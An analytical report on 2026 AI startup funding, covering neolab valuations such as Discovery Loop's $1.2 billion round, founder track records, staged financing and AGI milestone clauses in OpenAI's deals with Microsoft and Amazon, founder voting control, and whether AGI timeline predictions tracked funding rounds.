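Jeff Dean worked at Google for 27 years and co-founded its AI research team, Google Brain. In August 2026 he and three other senior Google researchers announced Discovery Loop, a startup that aims to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment and learning from the result. In December it closed a first funding round of $1.2 billion, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*.

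Discovery Loop did not disclose its valuation. It had earlier planned to raise $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion, according to Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026).

As evidence of progress, Dean wrote that the company's AI agents had completed more than 5,000 automatic "improvement cycles", but investors cannot tell from a count of cycles how much anything improved. He also claimed that each of its 43 employees was at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knew. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) points out that the company published no data to support this. The company has announced no product or launch date.

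More than 200 individuals invested, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. They can judge Dean's past work far better than most fund managers can, but that doesn't mean they have examined the new company's results. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also invested. It had employed all four founders for years and knew their work well, so its decision is probably the most informative, unless it mainly wanted to stay on good terms with them.

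### How much neolabs have raised

Estimates of the total range from $23 billion to $94.3 billion, mainly because people disagree about which companies are neolabs. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29, all founded within two years. Radical Ventures, which co-led Discovery Loop's round, counts more than 40. The highest total comes from Leonis Capital, a venture firm whose report Sina Tech published in Chinese translation. In *The Virgin Unicorns* (May 2026), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni counted only companies worth over $1 billion that had nothing on sale.

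| Source of the count | Neolabs | Money raised | Average per neolab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni | 12 | more than $29 billion | about $2.4 billion |
| The Economist, in Singh | 29 | $23 billion | $0.79 billion |
| Radical Ventures | more than 40 | about $40 billion | about $1 billion |
| Leonis Capital, in Sina Tech | 119 | $94.3 billion | $0.79 billion |

The Economist and Leonis arrive at the same average, so their totals differ because they count different numbers of companies. Leonis counts money raised since 2024, even by companies founded earlier, such as the French developer Mistral. It also includes makers of humanoid robots, drug discovery companies and developers of autonomous weapons.

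The 12 companies on Etzioni's list had raised more money than the 29 on The Economist's, so The Economist must have left out at least one large company that Etzioni included or counted its funding differently.

It is also unclear how many neolabs have products. Fewer than 35% of The Economist's 29 neolabs, or at most ten, had released a commercial product. Only 16 of Leonis's 119 had disclosed revenue, though others may have undisclosed revenue. Thinking Machines was selling access to Tinker, but *The Virgin Unicorns* classes Tinker as a limited research release.

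Some wider lists mix neolabs with much larger companies. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) values AI research labs at a combined $1.68 trillion, but OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and SSI account for nearly all of that.

### What determines their prices

*CEO of a $134 billion software giant blasts companies* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the software company Databricks, calling it "clearly a bubble" when companies raise billions with no revenue. But a lack of revenue does not by itself make a company overpriced. Biotechnology companies also spend years on research before they sell anything.

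Leonis finds an important difference between drug developers and neolabs. A new drug goes through a standard series of trials, and investors can revalue the company after each one. Neolabs choose their own milestones, keep most results private and rarely produce anything that investors can compare with another lab's work.

According to Leonis, investors rely instead on the founders' careers, the arrival of well-known researchers, computing contracts, and internal test results the company chooses to share. All of these can be good signs, but most show what has gone into the research rather than what it has produced. Investors also treat a rapid rise in a lab's valuation as a reason to pay more. Leonis calls this circular because investors are treating their own enthusiasm as evidence.

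As a result, very different companies can have similar valuations. Leonis gives the example of Mistral and the robotics company Skild, both valued at $14 billion. Mistral's valuation was 35 times its annual revenue of about $400 million, while Skild's was about 470 times the $30 million in revenue it had disclosed.

A high valuation can also help a neolab succeed by making hiring easier. To match a rival's offer of $100 million, a company valued at $12 billion has to give a researcher 0.83% of its shares. At a valuation of $40 billion, it has to give only 0.25%, so it can hire three times as many researchers on these terms for the same fraction of its shares. Their arrival may then persuade the next investors that the higher valuation was right. The shares may be worth less to researchers than the valuation implies, though, because employees' shares usually rank behind investors' if the company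 is sold.

Leonis Capital has an interest in its report's conclusion that cheaper labs suit venture investors better. It invests in young AI companies from a $25 million fund, which could buy only a tiny stake in a company like SSI. Anyone can still check the report's reasoning about returns.

Leonis considers a lab valued at $32 billion, as SSI was, that needs another $15 billion before it has anything to sell. If the lab is eventually worth $100 billion, today's investors make about 2.5 times their money after later investors take their share of the company. If failure leaves them with nothing, they need at least a 40% chance of that outcome to break even on average. Investors in a lab valued at $1 billion that needs only another $300 million would make about 87 times their money from the same $100 billion outcome, so they would need just over a 1% chance of it to break even.

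Backing a long shot therefore makes sense at Flapping Airplanes' January valuation, but is hard to justify at SSI's unless SSI could become worth far more than $100 billion. SSI's investors would need it to reach nearly $400 billion to make ten times their money.

### How well a founder's record predicts success

The best evidence on this question comes from ordinary companies. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used French government data on 121,936 companies founded between 1998 and 2010. They trained a statistical model to predict each company's performance from facts available at its founding, such as the founder's education and the company's location, then tested it on the most recent group of companies, which they had excluded from the training data.

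Venture investors were reasonably good judges. The typical company they backed ranked above 83% of companies in its predicted chance of a successful sale or stock market listing. But they also funded some companies that were poor prospects according to the model, and missed others that were good ones. Lyonnet and Stern estimate that investors' average return multiple would have been about 40% higher if they had dropped the half of their investments with the worst predictions.

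Part of the problem was that investors gave too much weight to certain traits. Founders from elite schools did succeed more often, but relative to the usual rate of venture backing, they were three times more likely to get funding than their prospects justified. The figure was two times for founders based in Paris and 1.4 times for men.

Lyonnet and Stern think investors overrate traits that are common among the most successful founders. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 founders went to elite schools. Ten founders built very large companies, and six of those ten went to elite schools. The other 94 elite graduates did not build a very large company, but an investor who looks only at the ten winners may conclude that elite graduates usually succeed.

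Investors can easily make the same mistake with former OpenAI and Google researchers, because such researchers founded several of the most successful AI developers. But the French study cannot show that investors overpaid for Sutskever or Dean, because helping to build the systems that modern AI is based on is much more specific evidence of ability than a degree. The study is more relevant to Flapping Airplanes, whose backers praised a founder's success in student debating and a fellowship for people who drop out of college.

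Lyonnet and Stern's return figures are also estimates, since they could not observe what investors would have earned from companies they never backed. The model used only recorded data, while investors met the founders and may have learned things that justified some of the apparent mistakes. However, Lyonnet and Stern cite a US study with a similar result, in which Jang and Kaplan found that a venture firm was skilled at picking startups but still gave too much weight to the founding team.

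Even an outstanding record may be hard to repeat at a new company. Murati and Sutskever did their best-known work at OpenAI, with many other talented people and a lot of computing power. An investor can see that the team succeeded, but it is much harder to tell how much of that success one member could reproduce elsewhere.

### What happened to Inflection and Adept

Inflection and Adept raised large sums on the strength of their founders before anyone used the word "neolab". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. The company released a chatbot and raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff, and paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Adept had raised more than $400 million to build AI that operates other software. Three months after the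 Inflection deal, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and much of his team, and licensed Adept's technology.

Neither company remained a frontier AI developer, despite its founders' excellent records. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and other companies from that period did far better. But the two cases gave investors a reason to think neolabs are safer than they look. Leonis argues that a strong team keeps some value even when its company cannot survive alone, which limits investors' losses.

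That floor protects early investors much better than later ones. If a lab raises $2 billion, spends $1.2 billion and then receives $1 billion for its team and technology, it has $1.8 billion to return, or 90% of what investors put in. If it had raised $7 billion and spent $6 billion, the same deal would leave it with $2 billion, or 29%.

Investors also get nothing if a rival hires the researchers one at a time, as OpenAI and Meta did with the co-founders of Thinking Machines. Radical Ventures warns that some deals for talent exclude investors or limit what they receive, and that the number of likely buyers is shrinking. Its base case for a neolab is still the sale of the lab or its team, and its optimistic case is that the lab joins the frontier. Radical Ventures has promoted neolabs and co-led a $1.2 billion round in one, evidently without expecting the typical neolab to achieve what it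 set out to do.

Selling the company can also reward successful research. The German software company SAP committed more than €1 billion when it bought Prior Labs in May 2026, according to Joshi and colleagues. Prior Labs makes AI models for data in tables, which general language models handle less well.

### The case for backing researchers early

Leonis thinks that probably only a few thousand people in the world know how to lead the training of a frontier model. If a handful of them leave a large company together, investors who wait for a product may have to pay much more to back the team, or may lose the chance altogether.

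OpenAI and Anthropic began without products, so a rule against funding researchers until they had customers would have excluded both companies. Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and investors who trusted that record in 2021 made an exceptionally successful investment.

But early investors in OpenAI and Anthropic paid much less. Anthropic's first round valued it at about $0.6 billion, and SSI's $32 billion valuation is more than 50 times that. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had raised $5.3 billion between them over seven years. Neolabs have raised roughly seven times as much in a single year, according to Radical Ventures. Neolabs also have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have customers and far more computing power. Investors who study only these two successes will overestimate the odds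 of success, for the reasons given in Jehiel's model of learning from projects that went ahead.

One great success could still pay for all the failures. If investors end up owning a fifth of each neolab on Leonis's list, and one neolab reaches the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic listed, their stake in it will be worth $300 billion, about three times what they have put into all 119. If the most valuable neolab reaches only $100 billion, their stake in it will be worth $20 billion, and the other 118 will have to return about $74 billion for investors to break even.

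## Staged payments, milestones and clauses about AGI

An investor who doubts a founder's forecast can pay part of the money now and promise the rest if the forecast starts to come true. Investors call this staged financing. It protects them even when a founder sincerely believes a claim that turns out to be wrong, because the remaining payments depend on results.

### A two-stage example

Suppose a developer needs $100 million to build a prototype and another $900 million to turn it into a product. The company will be worth $3 billion if the technology works and nothing if it doesn't. The founder puts the chance of success at 60%, and the investor puts it at 20%.

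The investor won't provide the whole $1 billion at the start, even for the entire company, because a 20% chance of $3 billion is worth only $600 million.

Now suppose the investor pays $100 million and waits for a test of the prototype. Working technology always passes, and technology that doesn't work passes one time in eight. The investor puts the chance of success at 20%, so expects a pass 30% of the time. A pass raises the estimate of success to 67%, which makes the company worth $2 billion, well above the $900 million it still needs.

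| | On the investor's estimate | On the founder's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the test | 30% | 65% |
| Average profit if the investor pays everything at the start | −$400 million | +$800 million |
| Average profit if the investor pays in two stages | +$230 million | +$1,115 million |

These profits are the founder's and investor's combined. The investor needs about 62% of the company to break even on the staged deal. The founder keeps the other 38%, which she thinks is worth about $690 million.

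An optimistic founder gives up little by accepting the condition. Technology that works always meets it, so she loses the second payment only if her shares would have been worthless anyway, which she thinks is fairly unlikely. A founder who privately agreed with the investor would expect a 70% chance of losing both the payment and her salary.

The benefit of staging depends on how well the test detects failures. If technology that doesn't work passed three times out of four, a pass would raise the investor's estimate of the chance that the technology works only to 25%. The company would then be worth $750 million, so nobody would pay the remaining $900 million. In this example, the investor can break even only if the test catches more than about 56% of the failures.

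### When optimists take the money early

Roth (2018), in *Flexibility Versus Agency*, modelled another benefit of staging. Founders who already have all the money may keep spending it after the evidence turns against their project, on comfortable offices or hopeless pet projects, and investors find it very hard to get the money back. In one of Roth's examples, with dollar figures added, a project needs up to $1.8 billion and should return $2.2 billion on average. The founder can raise $600 million at the start by selling about 54% of the company. She cannot raise $800 million at any price, because investors expect she would waste it too often.

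Raising money early also has advantages. A company with cash can hire people and sign contracts more easily, and its founder spends less time looking for investors.

Optimism has two opposite effects on how much money founders raise at the start. Optimistic founders are less likely to give up and waste the remaining money, so investors offer them better terms at the start. But they also expect good news to raise the share price later, which gives them a reason to wait. In Roth's model, optimists wait if the test between the two stages is informative, and raise more at the start than realistic founders if it is not.

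This result is worrying for investors in AGI, where informative tests are scarce, because it implies that overoptimistic founders will ask for the most money upfront where investors most need to hold some back. The large first rounds of neolabs are consistent with this, but a realistic founder who had to hire expensive researchers quickly might raise just as much. Roth's paper is also purely theoretical, and its model has only two stages.

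Investors can get some of the same protection without conditions by spreading their investment over several rounds. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. More than three quarters of that money came after the release of ChatGPT, when Microsoft could see the demand for it.

### Conditions in OpenAI's funding rounds

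OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 rounds came with conditions about its legal structure, under which a nonprofit controlled the company and limited investors' profits. Investors in the October 2024 round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company within two years. SoftBank's $40 billion commitment in March 2025 would have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

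OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). These conditions protected investors' claim on future profits, and everyone could tell whether OpenAI had met them, but they did not test anything OpenAI had said about its technology.

Nvidia's plan of September 2025 came closer to a technical milestone. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI put into use ten gigawatts of computing capacity built on Nvidia's systems, which would draw roughly the output of ten large nuclear power plants. The condition measured installed equipment, though, and OpenAI could install all of it without getting closer to AGI, so the condition did more to secure Nvidia's sales than to guard against an overoptimistic forecast.

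The plan was a letter of intent, which did not oblige Nvidia to pay. By April 2026 Nvidia and OpenAI had cut it substantially, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Insider. Nvidia contributed $30 billion to OpenAI's February 2026 round, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI*.

### Amazon's $35 billion commitment

The best-documented conditional deal is Amazon's, because Amazon had to file the terms with the SEC. In February 2026 it agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI shares by the end of March and another $35 billion later. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it could buy the second set of shares whenever it liked, but had to buy any that remained if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed on a US stock market. The agreement would lapse at the end of 2028.

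The share numbers in the contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), imply that both purchases have the same price of about $688 a share. This gave Amazon a valuable option, because it could buy $70 billion of shares for $35 billion if the share price doubled, and could wait if the price halved, unless something forced it to buy.

The milestones mattered most to OpenAI if its shares were worth less than $688, because Amazon would then have to overpay for them if OpenAI reached the milestone or listed. If the shares were worth more, Amazon would want to buy them before the agreement lapsed, with or without a milestone.

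Two days before the filing, The Information reported that the $35 billion might depend on a listing or on AGI, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. The filing confirmed that a listing was one trigger, but Amazon blacked out the definition of the other in the published contract.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." The remark does not rule out a contract that pays out when AGI is reached, though GeekWire took it as a sign that the deal had no AGI clause.

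Amazon then paid without waiting for OpenAI to go public. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after June without giving a reason, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). Neither of the reported conditions had been met, according to LiFO's *Amazon*, which draws on the Financial Times.

The contract suggests that at least the $13.7 billion was voluntary. A milestone would normally have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, but it could also choose to buy any portion at any time. The $13.7 billion may still have been obligatory, because the contract allowed a partial purchase if the law prevented a full one.

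Amazon had commercial reasons to pay early. OpenAI had agreed to expand its cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years and to use Amazon's own chips, and new cash would help it pay for this. GeekWire noted that the $35 billion agreement would also end if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ended. Whatever the reason, other investors should not treat Amazon's payment as evidence that OpenAI had passed a technical test.

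### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft would lose rights under its agreement with OpenAI if OpenAI succeeded in building AGI, the opposite of a normal milestone. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. OpenAI's nonprofit wanted to keep AGI available for its mission of benefiting humanity, regardless of what it had sold to fund the research.

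This meant the companies needed to know when AGI had arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traced how their answer changed.

| Date | How the companies would identify AGI | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Commercial rights to AGI technology |
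| 2023 (reported in 2024) | Systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | Commercial rights to AGI technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel of independent experts checks | Exclusive rights, and access to secret research methods if it had not already ended in 2030 |
| April 2026 | No longer needed for the payments or the licence | Nothing |

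Before the panel existed, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI. According to Fortune, Microsoft worried that OpenAI would do so too early. Windows Central describes claims that OpenAI had considered declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and under the October 2025 terms these payments would continue until the panel confirmed AGI. At the $2 billion a month that OpenAI reported in March 2026, Microsoft's share was about $4.8 billion a year. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to call a system AGI and Microsoft had one to deny it, even if they agreed on what it could do.

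The profit definition sounds absurd as a description of intelligence, because a chatbot well short of AGI could earn $100 billion, and AGI itself might earn little if rivals quickly copied it. It made more sense as a contract term, because it let the earliest investors collect their maximum profit before the clause took effect. But it depended on what OpenAI's systems were able to earn, not what they had already earned, so the companies could still have argued over a forecast.

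That threshold was also a long way off. The Decoder reported that in 2024 OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, and a source said that Microsoft would have access to everything OpenAI developed by 2030 in any case. An early declaration would have hurt Microsoft less than the clause alone suggests.

The expert panel stopped OpenAI from deciding alone whether it had reached AGI, but the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared that it had. Microsoft also protected itself by extending its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that the panel judged to be AGI, though it accepted that its access to OpenAI's research methods could end sooner.

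In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed the remaining uncertainty by agreeing that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

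### Whether AGI can be a milestone

A vague milestone can make a contract easier to sign but harder to carry out. Suppose an investor promises to buy $10 billion of shares in a developer if the developer achieves AGI by the end of 2028. The founder thinks the chance of this is 60%, and so expects to receive $6 billion on average. The investor thinks it is 10%, and so expects to pay $1 billion. Both are pleased with the deal, and the developer may announce that it has raised $10 billion.

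If a founder and an investor disagree only about how fast AI will improve, they will eventually find out who was right. But they may also mean different things by AGI. The founder may mean a system that does most office work, while the investor also expects it to run a laboratory without help. They may not discover this until the developer builds a system that meets only the founder's definition, when $10 billion depends on whether it counts as AGI.

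Even if AGI were perfectly defined, achieving it would be a poor condition for releasing most of a developer's funding, because the developer needs the money beforehand to pay for the computing that might produce AGI. After that, it should have no trouble finding investors. A useful milestone has to come early enough for the developer to spend the money and for the investor to stop paying if the research goes badly.

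#### What drug developers have that AI developers lack

Drug trials give investors agreed points at which to stop paying. Leonis contrasted them with the milestones neolabs choose for themselves. An early trial mainly checks whether a drug is safe enough to keep testing, later trials look for evidence that it works, and a large final trial usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers specify what will count as success before they see the results. A regulator that owns no shares in the company, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, then decides whether the drug can go on sale.

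Suppose the three phases cost $20 million, $60 million and $300 million, and a drug has a 50%, 30% and 60% chance of passing each in turn. Only 9% of drugs pass all three. An investor who had to pay for every phase in advance would spend $380 million per drug. An investor who can stop after a failure spends $95 million on average, because most drugs never reach the final trial. A successful drug must be worth about $4.2 billion for the first investor to break even, but only about $1.1 billion for the second.

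Drug milestones can cause disputes too. A large company that buys a smaller one may promise its former owners more money if a drug wins approval, then put little effort into developing the drug. A drug can also pass every trial but sell badly. But the buyer and the former owners rarely disagree about whether the regulator approved the drug.

AI developers and their investors could copy part of the staged payment system used in drug development by tying the next payment to an outside evaluator's test and agreeing on the passing score before training begins. The evaluator would have to keep the tasks out of the training data and make them hard enough to stay informative as models improve. Even then, investors would not know how often a pass leads to AGI, because they have no record like the one past trials provide for drugs.

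Revenue is the closest thing developers already have to an agreed test. A contract that released money once yearly sales reached $10 billion would protect an investor betting on useful products. An investor betting on AGI would learn less from that milestone, because a developer can reach it without AGI.

### Investors who give up control

Staged payments let investors stop funding a company, but voting rights let them do more, such as replace its managers or force a sale. Yet some investors in frontier AI have accepted very little control, even when investing large sums.

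When Thinking Machines Lab raised its first $2 billion, Data Phoenix reported, citing the Financial Times and The Information, that Mira Murati's vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. Several investors declined to join the round because the company offered too little detail about its product and finances.

Miller's argument about optimistic investors and price also applies to control. A founder who needs only a few backers can choose those who demand the least, and the more cautious investors who walk away have no say in the terms.

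Anthropic's founders arranged even firmer control before the company's stock market listing. Financial Express reports that, under the structure described in the prospectus, a company owned by the seven founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the founders, generally has the power to elect and remove the directors who are meant to form a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic warned investors that this arrangement could make it harder to replace its directors and managers and could prevent shareholders from selling to a buyer who offered more than the market price.

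Amazon also accepted non-voting shares when it invested $10 billion in Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. But Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* notes that such shares have historically kept similar deals out of formal merger reviews. Amazon may have preferred them for that reason. Anthropic also depends on Amazon's computing, which gives Amazon influence that ordinary shareholders lack.

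### The case for founder control

Anthropic says its structure protects its long-term strategy and mission. Shareholders may want a developer to take risks that are profitable for them but bad for everyone else, and founders with enough votes can refuse.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to delay a new model for six months of safety work. The delay would cost shareholders $20 billion. Releasing the model now carries a 1% chance of an accident that would bankrupt the company and do $5 trillion of damage to other people. That risk represents an average loss of $10 billion for shareholders, so they would do better on average by releasing the model now. But the average loss to everyone, including shareholders, is $60 billion, far more than the cost of the delay.

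Founders who care about that wider loss can use their votes to delay the release. But if they are overoptimistic about safety, they can use the same votes to overrule more worried shareholders. A founder who put the chance of an accident at 0.1% would estimate the average loss to everyone at only $6 billion, and would release the model. Anthropic's trust could then act as a check, if its directors judged the danger better than the founders did.

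Voting control also cannot remove all pressure from investors. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the decision surprised him, that he worried many employees would leave, and that he spoke to board members afterwards. Altman returned within days. The employees' threat to leave mattered at least as much as anything Microsoft did, but the board's legal power to choose the chief executive was not enough to make its choice last.

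A developer that needs more money soon is in a similar position. Its founders can outvote existing shareholders, but they cannot make anyone buy new shares. If new investors will buy only after seeing an optimistic forecast, the founders still have a reason to provide one.

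## Whether short timelines raised more money, and whether they held up

If competition for capital favours overoptimistic developers, those that expect AGI sooner should raise more money. Their claims should grow bolder when they are selling shares, and should later turn out too hopeful. Only a few companies have raised enough money to be useful test cases, but their leaders have made many predictions that specify dates.

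### What developers' leaders predicted

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects predictions by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the table uses several of them. The table's claims from the January 2026 meeting in Davos come from a World Economic Forum transcript and from *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). Altman's goal for an automated researcher comes from *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (HotNews.ro, 2026), which retells a Guardian article. Musk and Sutskever made their predictions in interviews.

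| Date and speaker | Claim | Money at the time | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, Shane Legg, DeepMind | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | DeepMind was a young startup | Open |
| April 2024, Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than the smartest person probably in 2025, or within two years | $6 billion round closed in May 2024 | Both dates passed without general agreement that it had happened |
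| September 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | $6.6 billion round closed in October 2024 | Open |
| January 2025, Altman | OpenAI knows how to build AGI, and AI agents will soon join the workforce | $40 billion round announced in March 2025 | Agents are in wide use, but people disagree about AGI |
| February 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027 | $3.5 billion round announced in March 2025 ($4.5 billion in Forge's figures) | Reached in parts of mathematics, open elsewhere |
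| October 2025, Altman | Internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which OpenAI may completely fail to meet | $122 billion round closed in March 2026 | Open |
| November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years | $3 billion already raised | Open |
| January 2026, Amodei | AI may do most or all of software engineers' work in 6 to 12 months, and beat people at everything in one to two years or a little longer | $30 billion round closed in February 2026 | First part largely met for writing code, second part open |
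| January 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade | Google's parent company pays | Open |
| January 2026, Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Language models will never reach human-level intelligence | About $1 billion raised in March 2026 | Open |

Musk's is the only prediction in the table that has clearly failed. Most of the others have not reached their dates.

### Whether shorter timelines raised more

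A timeline claim should affect what investors pay, because money that arrives sooner is worth more. If investors require a return of 20% a year, a company that will be worth $100 billion in two years is worth $69 billion today. If it takes ten years to reach that value, it is worth $16 billion today.

Developers with short timelines have raised the most money. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised far more than SSI or AMI Labs, whose founders expect a longer wait or think the field needs a different method. But this comparison is a poor test of whether investors reward short timelines, for two reasons.

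A developer that expects AGI soon seeks more money now to buy computing power. Suppose investors have equal confidence in two developers, and one asks for $50 billion while the other asks for $5 billion. The first raises ten times as much even if investors ignore its timeline. The price investors pay for their stake is therefore better evidence of what they believe than the amount a developer raises.

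Developers with short timelines may also build better products. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has credited growth in computing for much of the company's revenue growth. Knobloch reports in *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue* that OpenAI's available computing grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025. A founder who expects AGI soon may buy more computing, train a better model with it, and win customers. Investors who care only about customers will then fund that founder, whether or not they share the founder's beliefs about AGI.

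Anthropic's history helps separate the two effects, because Amodei's timeline changed little while the company's valuation rose sharply. Anthropic's sales were running at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, according to The Information (2025), and its next funding round valued it at roughly 60 times that figure. By Amodei's account, sales had reached about $10 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the next round valued the company at roughly 38 times that. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that sales were running at $47 billion a year, and its funding round that month valued it at roughly 21 times that.

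Investors paid less per dollar of Anthropic's sales as the predicted date came closer, when they should have paid more if they were paying mainly for the prediction. This ratio usually falls as a company grows, because nobody expects the fastest growth to last, so the fall does not prove that investors ignored the prediction. But sales growth is enough to explain the rise in Anthropic's valuation.

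#### Founders who say current methods fall short

Companies without revenue make a better comparison, because strong sales cannot explain their funding. Sutskever said that AI was returning to an "age of research" after five years in which developers mostly made their systems bigger. His company, SSI, reached a valuation of $32 billion even though he promised no breakthrough.

LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. He argues that language models succeed because language is easy, and that they lack a "world model" to predict the consequences of their actions. Many investors were open to this argument. Mint reports that many leading researchers think models like ChatGPT and Claude are a dead end, a view that the largest developers dispute. It also quotes David Cahn of Sequoia, an investor in Flapping Airplanes, who wanted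 to back a 22-year-old prepared to spend ten years trying to find AGI.

An investor can sensibly fund companies on both sides of this disagreement. Someone who owns shares in OpenAI stands to lose a lot if language models stall, but a stake in a company like AMI Labs might gain value in that case.

These examples are strong evidence against the idea that investors simply fund whoever predicts the earliest date for AGI. They are weaker evidence against the selection argument, which concerns how much founders think their own projects are worth. LeCun is pessimistic about his rivals' methods, but he calls his own approach "the next AI revolution". A founder who expects AGI in fifteen years can still overestimate their own chance of building it.

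### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

In January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis discussed their timelines on the same stage in Davos. They run comparable laboratories, but Amodei was raising money from investors at the time, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, funds Hassabis's laboratory.

The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded Amodei that he had predicted AI at the level of a Nobel laureate by 2026 or 2027. He replied that this would not turn out to be "that far off". He expected models that are good at coding and AI research to speed up progress by helping to build better models, and said some Anthropic engineers had already stopped writing code themselves. He acknowledged that AI could not speed up some steps, such as making chips or waiting for a model to finish training. The process could therefore take a few years, he said, but he found it hard to see how it could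 take longer.

Hassabis kept to his earlier estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He agreed that coding and mathematics would be easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, while testing a prediction in the natural sciences may require an experiment. He thought that current systems could not yet come up with a new question or theory and might lack one or two ingredients. Kahn reports that Hassabis also described them at Davos as "nowhere near" AGI.

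They therefore disagreed mainly about how quickly AI could take over AI research, and how far success in coding and mathematics would carry over to other work. Hassabis also defines AGI more strictly, which explains some of the gap between their dates. He requires it to have every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, and he would include control of robots.

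The contrast fits the selection argument, since Amodei needed investors and had the shorter timeline. But two people are a small sample, and Hassabis has incentives too. Google earns most of its money from an established business, and it may prefer customers and regulators to expect gradual change. It also owns part of Anthropic, so it gains if investors believe Amodei.

When Minton Beddoes asked whether companies like Anthropic could survive until they made enough money, Amodei talked about revenue rather than AGI. He said Anthropic's revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. Those figures are 2.4, 2.6 and 2.2 times as high as the ones later given in the prospectus, which were $41 million, $386 million and $4.59 billion.

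Amodei was probably describing the pace of sales at the end of each year. If sales grow steadily by a factor of *g* over a year, then:

year-end yearly pace ÷ revenue for the year = *g* × ln *g* ÷ (*g* − 1)

For tenfold growth, this ratio is 2.6, close to the ratios above. Amodei had called the figures revenue. Investors in Anthropic's funding round could see the difference in its accounts, but people watching the discussion could not.

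Some claims also become stronger when journalists repeat them. Amodei said on stage that AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. Kahn wrote that Amodei told an audience AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Kahn also reported a prediction that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years, but the discussion on stage was about half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei may have been blunter at another event that week. If he wasn't, Kahn's article makes him seem more reckless than he was.

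### Whether claims grow bolder around funding rounds

Belsunces Gonçalves writes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles". Several claims in the table were made shortly before a funding round closed, but the largest developers raise money so often that almost any statement will come shortly before a round closes.

Between December 2024 and November 2026, Anthropic closed four large rounds and its stock market listing. If "around a round" means the month it closed or the three months before, 19 of those 24 months qualify. A statement made in a randomly chosen month would have a 79% chance of looking as if Anthropic had timed it for investors.

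Comparing the same person's statements over time is more informative. In February 2025, Amodei's range was 2026 to 2027, with its midpoint at the start of 2027. In January 2026, while Anthropic was raising about 8.6 times the amount it had announced in March 2025, his range was about January 2027 to January 2028. Over those eleven months, the midpoint moved about six months later.

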